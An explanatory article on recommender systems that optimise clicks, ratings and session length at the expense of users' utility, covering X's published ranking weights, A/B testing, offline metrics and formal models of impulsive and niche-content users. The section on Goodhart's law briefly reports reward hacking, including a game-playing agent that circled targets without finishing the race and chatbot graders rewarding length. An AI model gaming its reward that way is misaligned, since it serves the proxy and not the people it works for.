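# Recommender systems that optimise clicks and ratings instead of what users want

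## What a recommender is trained on and what it is for

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses and orders items for a particular user, such as posts in a social feed, videos on a streaming site, products in a shop or shares in a brokerage app. It learns from what users did before. When someone clicks a headline, watches a video for four minutes, buys a lamp or gives a film three stars, the company records the reaction as evidence that the item suited that person. This record is called a *relevance signal*. *Engagement* covers the signals that consist of behaviour (clicks, viewing time, likes, shares, session length) and excludes ratings and survey answers.

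People open a feed or a shop to find something worth their time or money. *Utility* means how much good an item does the user by the user's own considered standards. Logs don't record utility, so companies optimise a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The proxy can go up while users are no better off, or worse off. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers measure utility.

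The standard definition of the recommendation problem already substitutes ratings for usefulness. Sun (2025) recounts in *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?* that an influential survey by Adomavicius and Tuzhilin defines a function r(u, i) as the usefulness of item i to user u. The recommender's task is to find, for each user, the item with the highest value of r. The survey adds that a rating usually represents this usefulness. Most later research dropped ratings and inferred usefulness from a yes-or-no record of whether the user played the song, bought the watch or stayed at the hotel. In Sun's view, the switch affects how researchers model the data and fit r, while the core problem stays the same. The mathematical problem is the same, but r, which was defined as usefulness, has become a prediction of whether somebody will click.

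### From logged reactions to a ranked feed

The most common technique is collaborative filtering. It uses a table with a row for every user, a column for every item and a tick wherever a user has interacted with an item. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the model predicts them from the ticks, so it recommends a film to someone because people with similar histories watched it. The method needs no description of the film, which makes it easy to apply to other kinds of item, such as lamps. It has trouble with new users and new items, which have no ticks yet.

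The social network X has published enough of its code to show the later steps. According to X (2026), the system first gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network, and filters out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) then takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of each of a list of actions. The list includes liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering and following the author, and also muting, blocking and reporting. A formula turns the estimates into one number:

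score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Muting, blocking and reporting carry negative weights. The system adjusts the scores a little, for instance to keep one author from filling the screen, then sorts the posts and shows the top ones. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post on the code, counts about sixty predicted reactions and a few thousand candidate posts, 35 of which reach the feed.

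X released the weights themselves in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) repeats the list that Business Insider drew from the code: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a given user will take that action, not a count of past actions. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, those three terms come to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. The popular reading that one copied link equals forty likes is therefore wrong. JOPR points out, from comments in the code, that rare actions need large weights to make any difference to the total.

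People choose these weights, and they change their minds. When Twitter, as X then was, first opened its code in 2023, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, read off a reply as worth 27 retweets. By August 2026 a reply was worth five. In December Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by an X user who follows each release, put the like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, against −43.2 in August. Frequent changes are normal across platforms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. (Outsiders also have to take it on trust that the published code is the code that runs, as commenters complained under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.)

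Companies usually decide whether a new set of weights is better than the old one by running an *A/B test*. Randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and after some days or weeks the company compares the two groups on a chosen metric. Because users were assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change in weights. The company keeps the version with the better result and starts the next test from there. This is a sound way to find out what caused the metric to change, but it can't establish whether that change was good for users.

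A proxy can enter at several of these steps. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) reviewed how large companies had adjusted their recommenders and found three usual places to apply a metric: in training, as part of what the model learns to optimise; at launch, to decide which changes go live; and at serving, where code adds, removes or reorders items directly. A company can fix one of these without changing the others, so a model trained on a better signal can still lose its A/B test if the test counts clicks.

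### Why anyone would trust a click

Behaviour is easy to collect as a signal, and every user supplies it continually. Ratings are closer to an opinion, but users have to stop to give them, and they have their own defects, which a later section covers. Behaviour is also harder to interpret than a table of recorded interactions suggests. Sun gives examples: a shopper may buy an item and then return it, a listener to a music stream can only skip songs rather than choose from a menu, and a job site may have no record of whether an applicant was hired.

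The argument for trusting behaviour anyway comes from the economic idea of *revealed preference*, that what people choose shows what they want. Sun explicitly applies this to recommenders, arguing that picking one item out of a list takes effort, so the pick is "a clear indication of user preferences". X makes the same assumption when it says that its feed's model uses a person's engagement history "to determine what content is relevant to you". The argument has some merit, because users know their own tastes better than a panel of raters does, and they give up more to make a choice than to answer a survey.

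Behaviour is weakest as evidence of preference where feeds operate, though. A click comes before the experience, so at best it shows what the user expected from a headline. When the next video starts automatically, the user may not have chosen anything. People also do things they don't endorse afterwards. Stray and colleagues point to research in which many people reported watching more television than they approved of in retrospect. In such cases, *stated preference*, what people say they want or value when asked, can differ from behaviour, and more behavioural data will not settle which of the two to believe. The definition of utility above puts the user's considered standards ahead of impulse. Someone who thinks people's choices are the only reliable evidence of their standards will see a much smaller gap between what recommenders optimise and what users want.

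### Relevance and utility in information retrieval

Librarians and computer scientists had a version of this argument about document search half a century ago. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) credits William Cooper with separating relevance from utility in 1971. A document is relevant if it pertains to the subject of a query, and has utility if it is of any use to the person asking. *Relevance* (Mizzaro, 1997), a history covering about 160 papers, gives a slightly different chronology. Cooper's 1971 paper defined relevance through logic, so that a sentence is relevant to a statement if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which that statement, or its negation, follows. He explicitly contrasted relevance with utility only in 1973, in two papers arguing that utility was the proper standard for judging a search system.

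A document can be on topic but of no use to a reader who already knows it. Cooper thought utility also depended on accuracy, credibility and recency, among other things, and matching the subject doesn't guarantee any of them.

Relevance was still preferred to usefulness because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, outside annotators can judge whether a text is about a subject, whereas usefulness varies with the person and the task. According to Mizzaro's history, Ellis called this the paradox of relevance in 1984: the closer a notion of relevance comes to what it is meant to capture, the harder it is to measure. Mizzaro also reports some early evidence that the easier measure had drifted from usefulness. In studies from the early 1990s, Su compared 20 measures of a search system with users' verdicts on whether the search had succeeded. Seven of them correlated with success, but precision, the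 share of retrieved documents that are relevant, did not.

Clicks looked like an improvement on topical matching. Zhang and colleagues describe clicks and purchases as a more direct reflection of satisfaction than a topical match, which seems fair for purchases in particular. The word "relevant" carried over to recommenders, but its meaning changed from "about the right subject" to "likely to get a reaction".

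### Three items in two orders

A ranking by reactions can differ from a ranking by utility, as in this invented example of a feed with three items to rank. The last column of the table is the chance of a click multiplied by the item's value to users who click, in arbitrary units, assuming that users who scroll past get no value.

| Item | Chance of a click | Worth to those who click | Expected utility per showing |
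|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Funny clip | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Teaser headline | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Ranking by clicks puts the teaser first, the clip second and the tutorial last, while ranking by expected utility reverses that order. The click model's prediction is correct, since the teaser's true click rate is 30%. Changing the weight on clicks doesn't help, because multiplying it by ten multiplies every score by ten and leaves the order the same.

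An A/B test can make things worse. Say the feed has one free slot, which the current version fills with the clip and a new version fills with the teaser. Clicks per showing rise 50%, from 0.2 to 0.3, so the company keeps the new version. Expected utility falls from 0.4 to 0.15, but the test report doesn't include it.

The order can change only if the recommender also uses a signal that tracks what the click was worth. Adding such signals is roughly how the industry responded to clickbait. Stray and colleagues relate that early recommenders tuned for clicks favoured attention-grabbing titles, so Yahoo and Facebook added dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list. Later, companies including Facebook and Flipboard trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than hand-made metrics alone. In the example, dwell time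 would probably lower the teaser's rank, but it might also raise the rank of a clip that people watch on a loop. Stray and colleagues similarly warn that moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

### Offline scores and their answer keys

Researchers outside the big platforms can rarely run A/B tests, so they rely on *offline evaluation*, which tests a recommender on stored data without showing its output to anyone. Typically, the researcher hides each user's last interaction, trains the model on the rest, generates a ranked list for each user and checks where the hidden item appears in it.

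- *Hit rate* is the share of cases in which the hidden item is among the top few.
- *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) averages 1 divided by the item's position, so second place earns 1/2 and third place 1/3.
- *NDCG*, normalised discounted cumulative gain, adds up the value of the listed items, counts lower positions less, and divides by the score of the best possible order. The usual discount divides an item's value by the base-2 logarithm of its position plus one, which leaves 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place and 0.5 in third.

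If each of the three items is shown 100 times, the log will contain 30 clicks on the teaser, 20 on the clip and 10 on the tutorial. The test then hides each of these 60 clicks in turn and scores both orders.

| Order | Hit rate (top 1) | MRR | NDCG, clicks as key | NDCG, expected utility as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser, clip, tutorial | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Tutorial, clip, teaser | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

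For the click order, the MRR is (30 × 1 + 20 × 1/2 + 10 × 1/3) / 60 = 0.72. This order scores higher on all three metrics when clicks are treated as the correct answers. The last column replaces the hidden click with the items' expected utilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.15), and there the click order scores lower. Both NDCG columns use the same formula.

A *behavioural reference* is an answer key made from what users chose, and a *utility reference* is one made from a measure of utility. Nearly all public datasets come with a behavioural reference. A few recent benchmarks try to supply a utility reference, including Conv-FinRe, which is discussed in its own section below.

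Offline scores can misrepresent even how well a model predicts behaviour. Sun shows that the usual ways of splitting the data often let a model learn from interactions that happened after the recommendation would have been made. In groceries and food delivery, where people reorder the same things, a model can also get much of its accuracy by listing a user's past purchases. Careful researchers can fix these faults of method, but a model that did well on a flawless test of click prediction would still rank the teaser first.

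### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general form of the problem is called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary economics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

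In machine learning, *reward hacking* means scoring well on a proxy in ways that do not serve, or that damage, the goal behind it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

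At least three different things can go wrong in recommenders, and they call for different remedies. One is omission, where the relevance signal lacks something that matters, as clicks in the example lack the worth of the item. Perfect predictions and unlimited data would not help with this, but *utility grounding* would. It means tying training or evaluation to a measure of utility distinct from the relevance signal.

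Selecting the items with the highest scores favours those whose scores are too high, even when the signal is right on average. Suppose a company shows each of 1,000 clips 100 times, and every clip has a true click rate of 20%. Through luck alone, the top clip will show a rate of about 33%. The same problem arises with errors in the signal as a measure of utility. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an item that scores 2 above average on M is on average only 1 above average on G, but higher-scoring items are still better on average. If extreme errors are common enough (technically, if ξ has a power-law tail thicker than that of G), a higher M goes with a lower G among the highest scorers. Working out which case a real feed resembles takes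 both mathematical models and data.

Selecting for a proxy can also push a system outside the range where anyone has checked that proxy. Viewing time might track value reasonably well in sessions of up to an hour but poorly in six-hour sessions. *Embedded Agency*, following a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, calls this extremal Goodhart and says it is harder to foresee than ordinary error because the behaviour changes abruptly.

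In the remaining failure, optimisation changes the users or the supply of items so that the signal rises but utility does not. Authors who learn that replies bring reach will write posts to attract replies. X seems to have met this problem. Mick reports that X now labels such posts and says it ignores predicted replies to them when ranking, but one switch is missing from the public code and Mick could not confirm that the rule is live. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) classifies deliberate gaming of a metric as adversarial Goodhart, again following Manheim and Garrabrant.

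A measure can drift away from what users want even when nobody is gaming it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), on models that grade a chatbot's answers, gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to favour length, and selecting on its grades then yields longer answers that are no better. Selecting articles by dwell time could easily have the same effect. Users who see teasers every day may also get into the habit of clicking them, which raises the click rate even though the teasers are as empty as before. A study that compares clicks with utility on a single day can detect something that clicks leave out, but it will miss these changes, which may take months.

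A ranking model like X's estimates probabilities and doesn't learn by trial and error, as the boat program did, so "hacking" may seem an odd word for what it does. The better the model gets, the closer its estimate for the teaser will be to 30%. The pressure comes from the steps around the model. Sorting picks a few dozen posts from a few thousand at every refresh, and A/B testing selects among versions of the system in the same way. If engineers try fifty changes in a year and keep those that raise clicks, they will keep some that serve users and some that raise clicks by other means, because the test can't distinguish between them. The company and its software together search for a high score much as the boat program did, only more slowly and with people involved, none of whom needs to intend the result or even notice it. Some recommenders do learn by reinforcement, with a whole session's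 engagement as the reward, and the term applies to them in its original sense.

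## Mathematical models of the gap between engagement and utility

The example of the tutorial, the clip and the teaser took the worth of each item as given, and a company that knew it could have ranked by it. Real companies have to infer it from behaviour. Two mathematical models give different reasons to doubt that even a company that cared only about its users' good could do this. In one, users keep scrolling when they would rather stop. In the other, users always choose the option that is best for them, but a click on a mildly pleasant item looks the same as a click on the best thing they saw all year.

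### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a well-meaning platform that takes its users' behaviour at face value. The model deliberately leaves out advertising income to see how much harm this mistake can do by itself. The paper illustrates the mistake with a party host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it, assuming the guest is enjoying them, when the guest was hoping somebody would move the bowl.

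In one model, a user scrolls through a feed one item at a time and has two selves, a considered one that looks ahead and an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen. The model uses four numbers to describe a visit.

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self, for as long as that self wants more.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
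- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without stopping to decide. They call this moreishness, from the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A visit then has two parts. In the first, the considered self benefits from the feed. It wants the first item for certain, the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of wanted items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each wanted item gives a net gain of v − W.

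Once interest runs out, the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). They bring the considered self nothing, and each costs W in time. Adding the two stretches gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app. If the second formula is negative, the user stays away, and both length and utility are zero. To make this decision, people need only a fair idea of how good their visits tend to be, not knowledge of their own p and q.

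The table takes v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Longer span | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some moreishness | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles both the session length and the benefit. Raising p to 5/6 also doubles the session length, but the user wanted none of the added items, and the benefit falls to zero; at any higher p, the user quits.

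A company that ran A/B tests on session length would approve every step from 5 items to 10, and then lose the user on the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only the moreishness of its feed, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. They connect this result with the familiar observation that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among a platform's heaviest users, so the company sees their use as a growing success until they leave.

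### What session data cannot settle

If we know only that the average session went from 5 items to 10, we can't tell which change took place. Platforms store the length of every session, and the full distribution holds more information than the average. But it helps less than one would hope in this model, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the distribution unchanged. A session's length is the sum of two waiting times, one depending on q and the other on p, and the sum is the same in either order.

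Suppose each item is worth 4 and W = 1, as before. A feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 has an average session of 6 items and a utility of 15 − 1 = 14. A feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 has the same average and the same distribution of session lengths, but its utility is 6 − 4 = 2. Session-length data therefore can't distinguish the two feeds, however much is collected. The value v is even harder to infer, because it doesn't appear in the formula for session length and affects behaviour only through the decision to visit or stay away.

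Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would have the same difficulty as the company, because they would have to guess from the same records.

This analysis treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. One could object that the impulsive self's enjoyment counts too. If each "unwanted" item gave the whole person pleasure worth W, the negative term would vanish, and longer sessions would again be a fair sign of happier users, at least when value per item stays constant. Defining utility by considered standards assumes that this enjoyment doesn't count, and the mathematics can't show whether that assumption is right.

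### Salad and junk food

A company chooses topics, video lengths and creators, and these choices determine p, q and v, which it can't set directly and never sees. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the company can reach the *content manifold*. (In mathematics, a manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) A company that optimises engagement chooses among these combinations using only session length.

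Whether increasing engagement also increases utility depends on the content. People may well eat more of the better salads, but what makes them eat more junk food is often what makes it bad for them. Most content is probably a mixture, since the things that grab people are often enjoyable as well. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q fixed at 0.8 and W at 1, utility climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, where the session is 6.2 items long. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls. The longest session the user will put up with is about 14.5 items, at p = 0.905, and it is worth nothing to them. Cutting out everything moreish would therefore reduce utility in this case, but by much less than maximising session length would.

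Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is not the best one, it either is more moreish than the best feed or has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can arise without impulsive viewing. For example, someone who wants to fix a tap might watch a compact series of videos with q = 0.8 and v = 2, which takes 5 items and yields a utility of 5. A padded series with q = 0.9 and v = 1.4 takes 10 items and yields 4. A viewer of the padded series wants every video because the job isn't finished, but would be better off with the compact series.

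They also work out when engagement is a good guide. Suppose no feed within reach has a moreishness above some limit α, and all feeds have a value per item within β of some figure v₀. Then picking the feed with the longest sessions costs the user, compared with the best feed, no more than

2β × (session length on the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With v₀ = 2, α and β both 0.05, and a best session of 5 items, the loss is at most 0.61 out of a utility of about 5, which seems tolerable. If moreishness can reach 0.5, the bound rises to 2.55, about half of what the user stood to gain. Both conditions concern quantities that engagement data don't contain, so a company can't tell from those data whether the conditions hold.

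Kleinberg and colleagues also extend the model to the layout of sites that offer a choice of what to watch next. Showing more thumbnails gives the considered self better options, but it also raises the chance that one of them hooks the impulsive self first. If each thumbnail does so with probability 0.1, the chance is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. The number that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for users. However, they construct a case in which it is lower, because users who fear getting sucked in become pickier about staying.

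### Other data that might help

The simplest remedy is to ask people. Surveys yield far fewer responses than logs do clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out what sort of manifold the company is on, and then deciding how far to trust engagement. In their model, beyond a certain session length, longer sessions go with higher utility if q is larger than p, and with lower utility if p is larger. A survey that asks how worthwhile a visit was can therefore reveal which is larger, which can't be determined from session lengths alone. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

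A company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. If someone wanted 5 items and consumed 10, then 5 were unwanted, so p/(1 − p) = 5 and p = 5/6. Measuring regretted time helps diagnose a problem, but minimising it is a poor goal, because a person who never visits regrets nothing. Even the best possible feed in the mixed example above includes about 1.2 regretted items per visit.

The company's records of how many people visit already contain some relevant information. People differ in what else they could be doing, so suppose that W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the users of the feed with v = 2 and q = 0.8. At p = 5/6, everyone still visits and sees 10 items on average. If p rises to 10/11, the average visit grows to 15 items, but only the third of users with the least to do elsewhere still visit. A report on engagement per visitor would show a 50% improvement,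 even though total engagement had halved.

Changes to the interface can help show how moreish a feed is. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item that has little value and hardly ever hooks or satisfies anyone, and they show that mixing sources of content averages their p, q and v. Suppose every tenth item is an idealised break that has no value and never hooks or satisfies anyone. On the feed with p = 5/6, the session shrinks from 10 items to 8.6 and utility rises from 0 to 1.4. On the feed with no moreishness, the session grows to 5.6 items, breaks included, and utility falls from 5 to 4.4. A sharp drop in use after the company adds breaks would therefore point to a moreish feed. Autoplay works in the opposite direction. If switching it on adds far more viewing of celebrity gossip than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

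These inferences depend on an assumption about how the feature affects people, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, and that assumption can be wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a short-video platform that promoted bedtime reminders recorded by celebrities. Late-night use and total use both rose, because the campaign also changed what the recommender learned and improved its matches.

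A more ambitious proposal uses the time between visits. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, object that the two-selves model makes visiting all or nothing, whereas real people come more often or less often depending on how satisfied they are. They model the rate at which a user returns with a Hawkes process, a tool in which each event makes further events more likely for a while:

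return rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁ × age) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂ × age))

Here age is the time since that visit. The first term is the pull of impulse and the second is the pull of utility. Their strengths, a₁ and a₂, depend on how well the items in that visit matched the user's impulsive and considered tastes. The key assumption is that b₁ exceeds b₂, so impulse fades faster. Agarwal and colleagues set b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1 in their experiments, so after one unit of time the pull of impulse is down to 2% of its initial strength and the pull of utility to 37%. They prove that, under some technical conditions, enough data on return times will separate the two pulls.

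This addresses the identification problem by using return times instead of behaviour within a session, and I expect return times to carry some information about value that viewing time lacks. But the proof separates an influence that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, and treating the slow one as utility is an assumption. A habit that lasts for months would be counted as utility. The model explicitly leaves out long-term addiction, which is exactly the case in which the two would be confused. One technical condition is also awkward in practice, because it requires that what a user sees not depend on when they visited before, and a feed that learns from every visit violates this. The tests used only synthetic data.

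### Steering the feed

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users can defend themselves only by leaving. Real users also train their feeds, for instance by scrolling quickly past things they don't want to see more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, also models the user as two selves and studies when this training works. The considered self decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive self decides for how long, and the algorithm learns from these decisions and maximises engagement.

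Suppose there are two kinds of item. Kind *a* holds everybody's attention longer, but this user gets more out of kind *b*. Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music at work and also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Write r(a) and r(b) for the rewards. A user who accepts *a* every time collects r(a) at every step. A user who refuses it gets nothing now and r(b) at every step afterwards, once the algorithm has adapted. If the user discounts each further step by a factor γ, refusing pays when γ × r(b) is greater than r(a). In terms of the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the user looks ahead, the condition is:

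planning horizon > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

If *b* is worth 10 to a user and *a* is worth 5, looking two steps ahead is enough. If *a* is worth 9, the user has to look ten steps ahead. Anyone who looks less far ahead accepts *a* every time and ends up with the feed that suits the algorithm's objective. This threshold applies when the algorithm's expectations are weighted heavily towards users who really prefer *a*. A user whose tastes are common enough can steer the feed with less effort.

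A button that takes a little effort to press makes this easier, because the user can object to an item without giving it up. Suppose that *a* holds attention twice as long as *b*, and that pressing the button lowers the user's utility by 0.5. In the case where *a* is worth 9, the necessary horizon falls from ten steps to six. The "not interested" option on X, which has a large negative weight, seems to be such a signal. Shirali's result is less pessimistic than the two-selves model, but it relies on the strong assumptions that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm has full information about how every type of user behaves.

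In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain why recommending the most valuable items can fail even when a company knows every item's true value. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. In their model, every option has an enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and the options always include something off the platform.

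Here is an invented case in which the user weights enrichment and temptation equally.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Drama | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |

If the company recommends only the documentary, the user scrolls elsewhere and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the drama, the user watches it and gets 5. Adding the gossip clip beside the drama lowers this to 2. Anwar and colleagues prove that if a company knows everything about its users except which outside option they have at that moment, it does best by recommending at each step the item with the highest expected enrichment, including what the user would get from the outside option if they turned the item down. This can mean recommending nothing to a student who ought to be revising for an exam.

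Anwar and colleagues model which item people choose, while Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay. Anwar and colleagues think their results fit Netflix or YouTube better than a social feed, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same. To learn enrichment from data, they assume people give it more weight when rating an item than when picking one. This seems right for most people, but it makes the method depend on the quality of the ratings.

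### Users who choose well

Engagement and utility can diverge even when users don't act on impulse. In a 2024 model of popular and niche content, users never do anything they would regret. The platform shows two items at a time, and the user chooses one of them or does something else. The value of each option at that moment is its usual value to that user plus a random element for mood and circumstances. The user chooses the option with the highest value.

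If the random element follows the distribution that economists normally use, the chance that the user picks a given option is e^u, where u is the option's usual value, divided by the sum of e^u over all the options. The expected worth of whatever the user picks is the natural logarithm of that sum. Doing something else has a usual value of 0, so it adds 1 to the sum.

A popular item is usually worth 1 to every user. A niche item is usually worth −1 to most users, but about 1/*s* to its fans, who make up a small share *s* of users. If 1% of users are fans, the item is worth about 100 to each of them. The platform can't tell in advance who the fans are.

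Two popular items give a sum of 1 + 2e = 6.44. Engagement, the probability that the user picks one of the items, is 5.44/6.44, or 84.5%, and expected utility is ln 6.44 = 1.86. If a niche item replaces one of the popular ones, the sum for nearly everybody falls to 1 + e + 1/e = 4.09, so engagement is 3.09/4.09, or 75.5%, and utility is ln 4.09 = 1.41. But a fan of the niche item gets utility of about 1/s, where s is the share of users who are fans, so fans add about 1 to average utility however small s is. The table gives the limit as s tends to zero and includes a feed of two niche items for comparison.

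| Items shown | Engagement | Utility of users who aren't fans | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84.5% | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | 75.5% | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Two niche | 42.4% | 0.55 | 1.55 |

The swap lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises mean utility by 29.3%, so a company that tests for engagement will reject it. One niche item is enough because a fan will take it almost every time, and a second would only drive other users away.

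Mean utility rises, but almost everyone loses 0.45, or 24% of what they had. With 100 users, one of whom is a fan, the other 99 lose about 45 units in total and the fan gains about 98. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one accepts adding up utility across people. Someone who cared about the typical user would prefer the engagement maximiser here.

When users visit repeatedly, the platform can learn who the fans are. People who aren't fans pass over the niche item about 91% of the time, and fans almost never do, so a single showing identifies most of the majority, and the platform can go back to showing them two popular items. Only the few who keep picking niche items continue to see them. For a far-sighted platform, one that gives great weight to future visits, engagement falls by 0.011% and mean utility rises by 53.7%. The utility gain is that large because the majority return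 to 1.86 while the fans still add 1 to the average, and 2.86/1.86 is about 1.537. The fans still receive the whole gain, but the others now lose utility only briefly.

An engagement maximiser won't discover this even if it gives weight to future clicks. Finding a fan raises that person's rate of engagement only from 84.5% to nearly 100%. When fans are rare enough, that gain is smaller than the loss of clicks from looking for them.

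The click rate also doesn't measure how much a fan gains. A user for whom the niche item is worth 10 picks it over a popular one and the outside option 99.98% of the time. If it were worth 100, the rate could rise by only 0.02 percentage points. Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers face a similar problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that populations with fundamentally different welfare can produce identical comparisons, so the comparisons don't in general determine the best answer for a group. A system might still do approximately well, and theorists use a measure called distortion for how badly it could do in the worst case.

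The size of the gain comes from the assumption that the fewer fans an item has, the more each fan gains from it, in proportion. If instead 1% of users are fans and each values the niche item at 5, the swap lowers mean utility by 22% on a single visit. To break even on that visit, each fan would have to value the niche item at about 47, compared with 1 for a popular item. That seems high for a song, though perhaps not for a video that leads someone to their profession. Over many visits, the break-even value is far lower because the majority's loss is brief. The basic derivation also assumes that the platform knows how value is distributed across users, a strong assumption that a later part of the analysis relaxes.

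### Where the predictions differ

In both models, the platform observes users' choices but not their utility. The models differ on what goes wrong and what a company should look for.

| | Two selves | Popular and niche |
|---|---|---|
| How users choose | Impulse sometimes takes over | They take the best option on offer |
| What engagement leaves out | Whether the user wanted to continue | How much the chosen item was worth |
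| Who loses | People who stay longer than they meant to | Fans who never see what would suit them |
| Visible symptoms | Regretted time, users who quit abruptly | Hardly any |
| Effect of a better feed on engagement | Can be a large fall | A small fall if the platform is far-sighted |

The row on symptoms matters most in practice. A survey about regretted time would not reveal a problem in the popular-and-niche world, because nobody there regrets anything. The fans are content with their popular items and don't know what they are missing. A company could remove all moreishness from its feed without narrowing this second gap. The remedy is to show people a few unfamiliar items and ask how much they got out of them, which breaks and time limits would not do.

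The models also differ in how much a company must give up to serve users better. In the two-selves model, reducing moreishness shortens sessions, which would reduce revenue for a business that sells advertising by the minute. In the popular-and-niche model, a patient company gives up almost nothing, so a failure to serve the fans would have more to do with what the company measures than with greed. One feed could have both problems.

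Proofs like these can refute the general claim that longer sessions mean happier users, even for a platform with good intentions and plentiful data. Kleinberg and colleagues also state conditions under which the claim would be nearly true. But the values in the examples, such as p = 5/6 and a fan who values a video at 100, are illustrative. If most real feeds have a p of 0.05 and items of similar value, engagement is a decent proxy for utility and the problem is minor. If p is commonly 0.8, much scrolling is worth little to the people who do it. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open the empirical question of which properties content on existing platforms has.

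Their model also assumes that the user doesn't change. Items don't become more moreish with repeated use, and p stays constant however long the user scrolls, although they cite evidence that habit plays a large part in overuse. Researchers who want to model how tastes and creators change along with the feed generally have to use simulations.

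## Simulated users with a utility set by the designer

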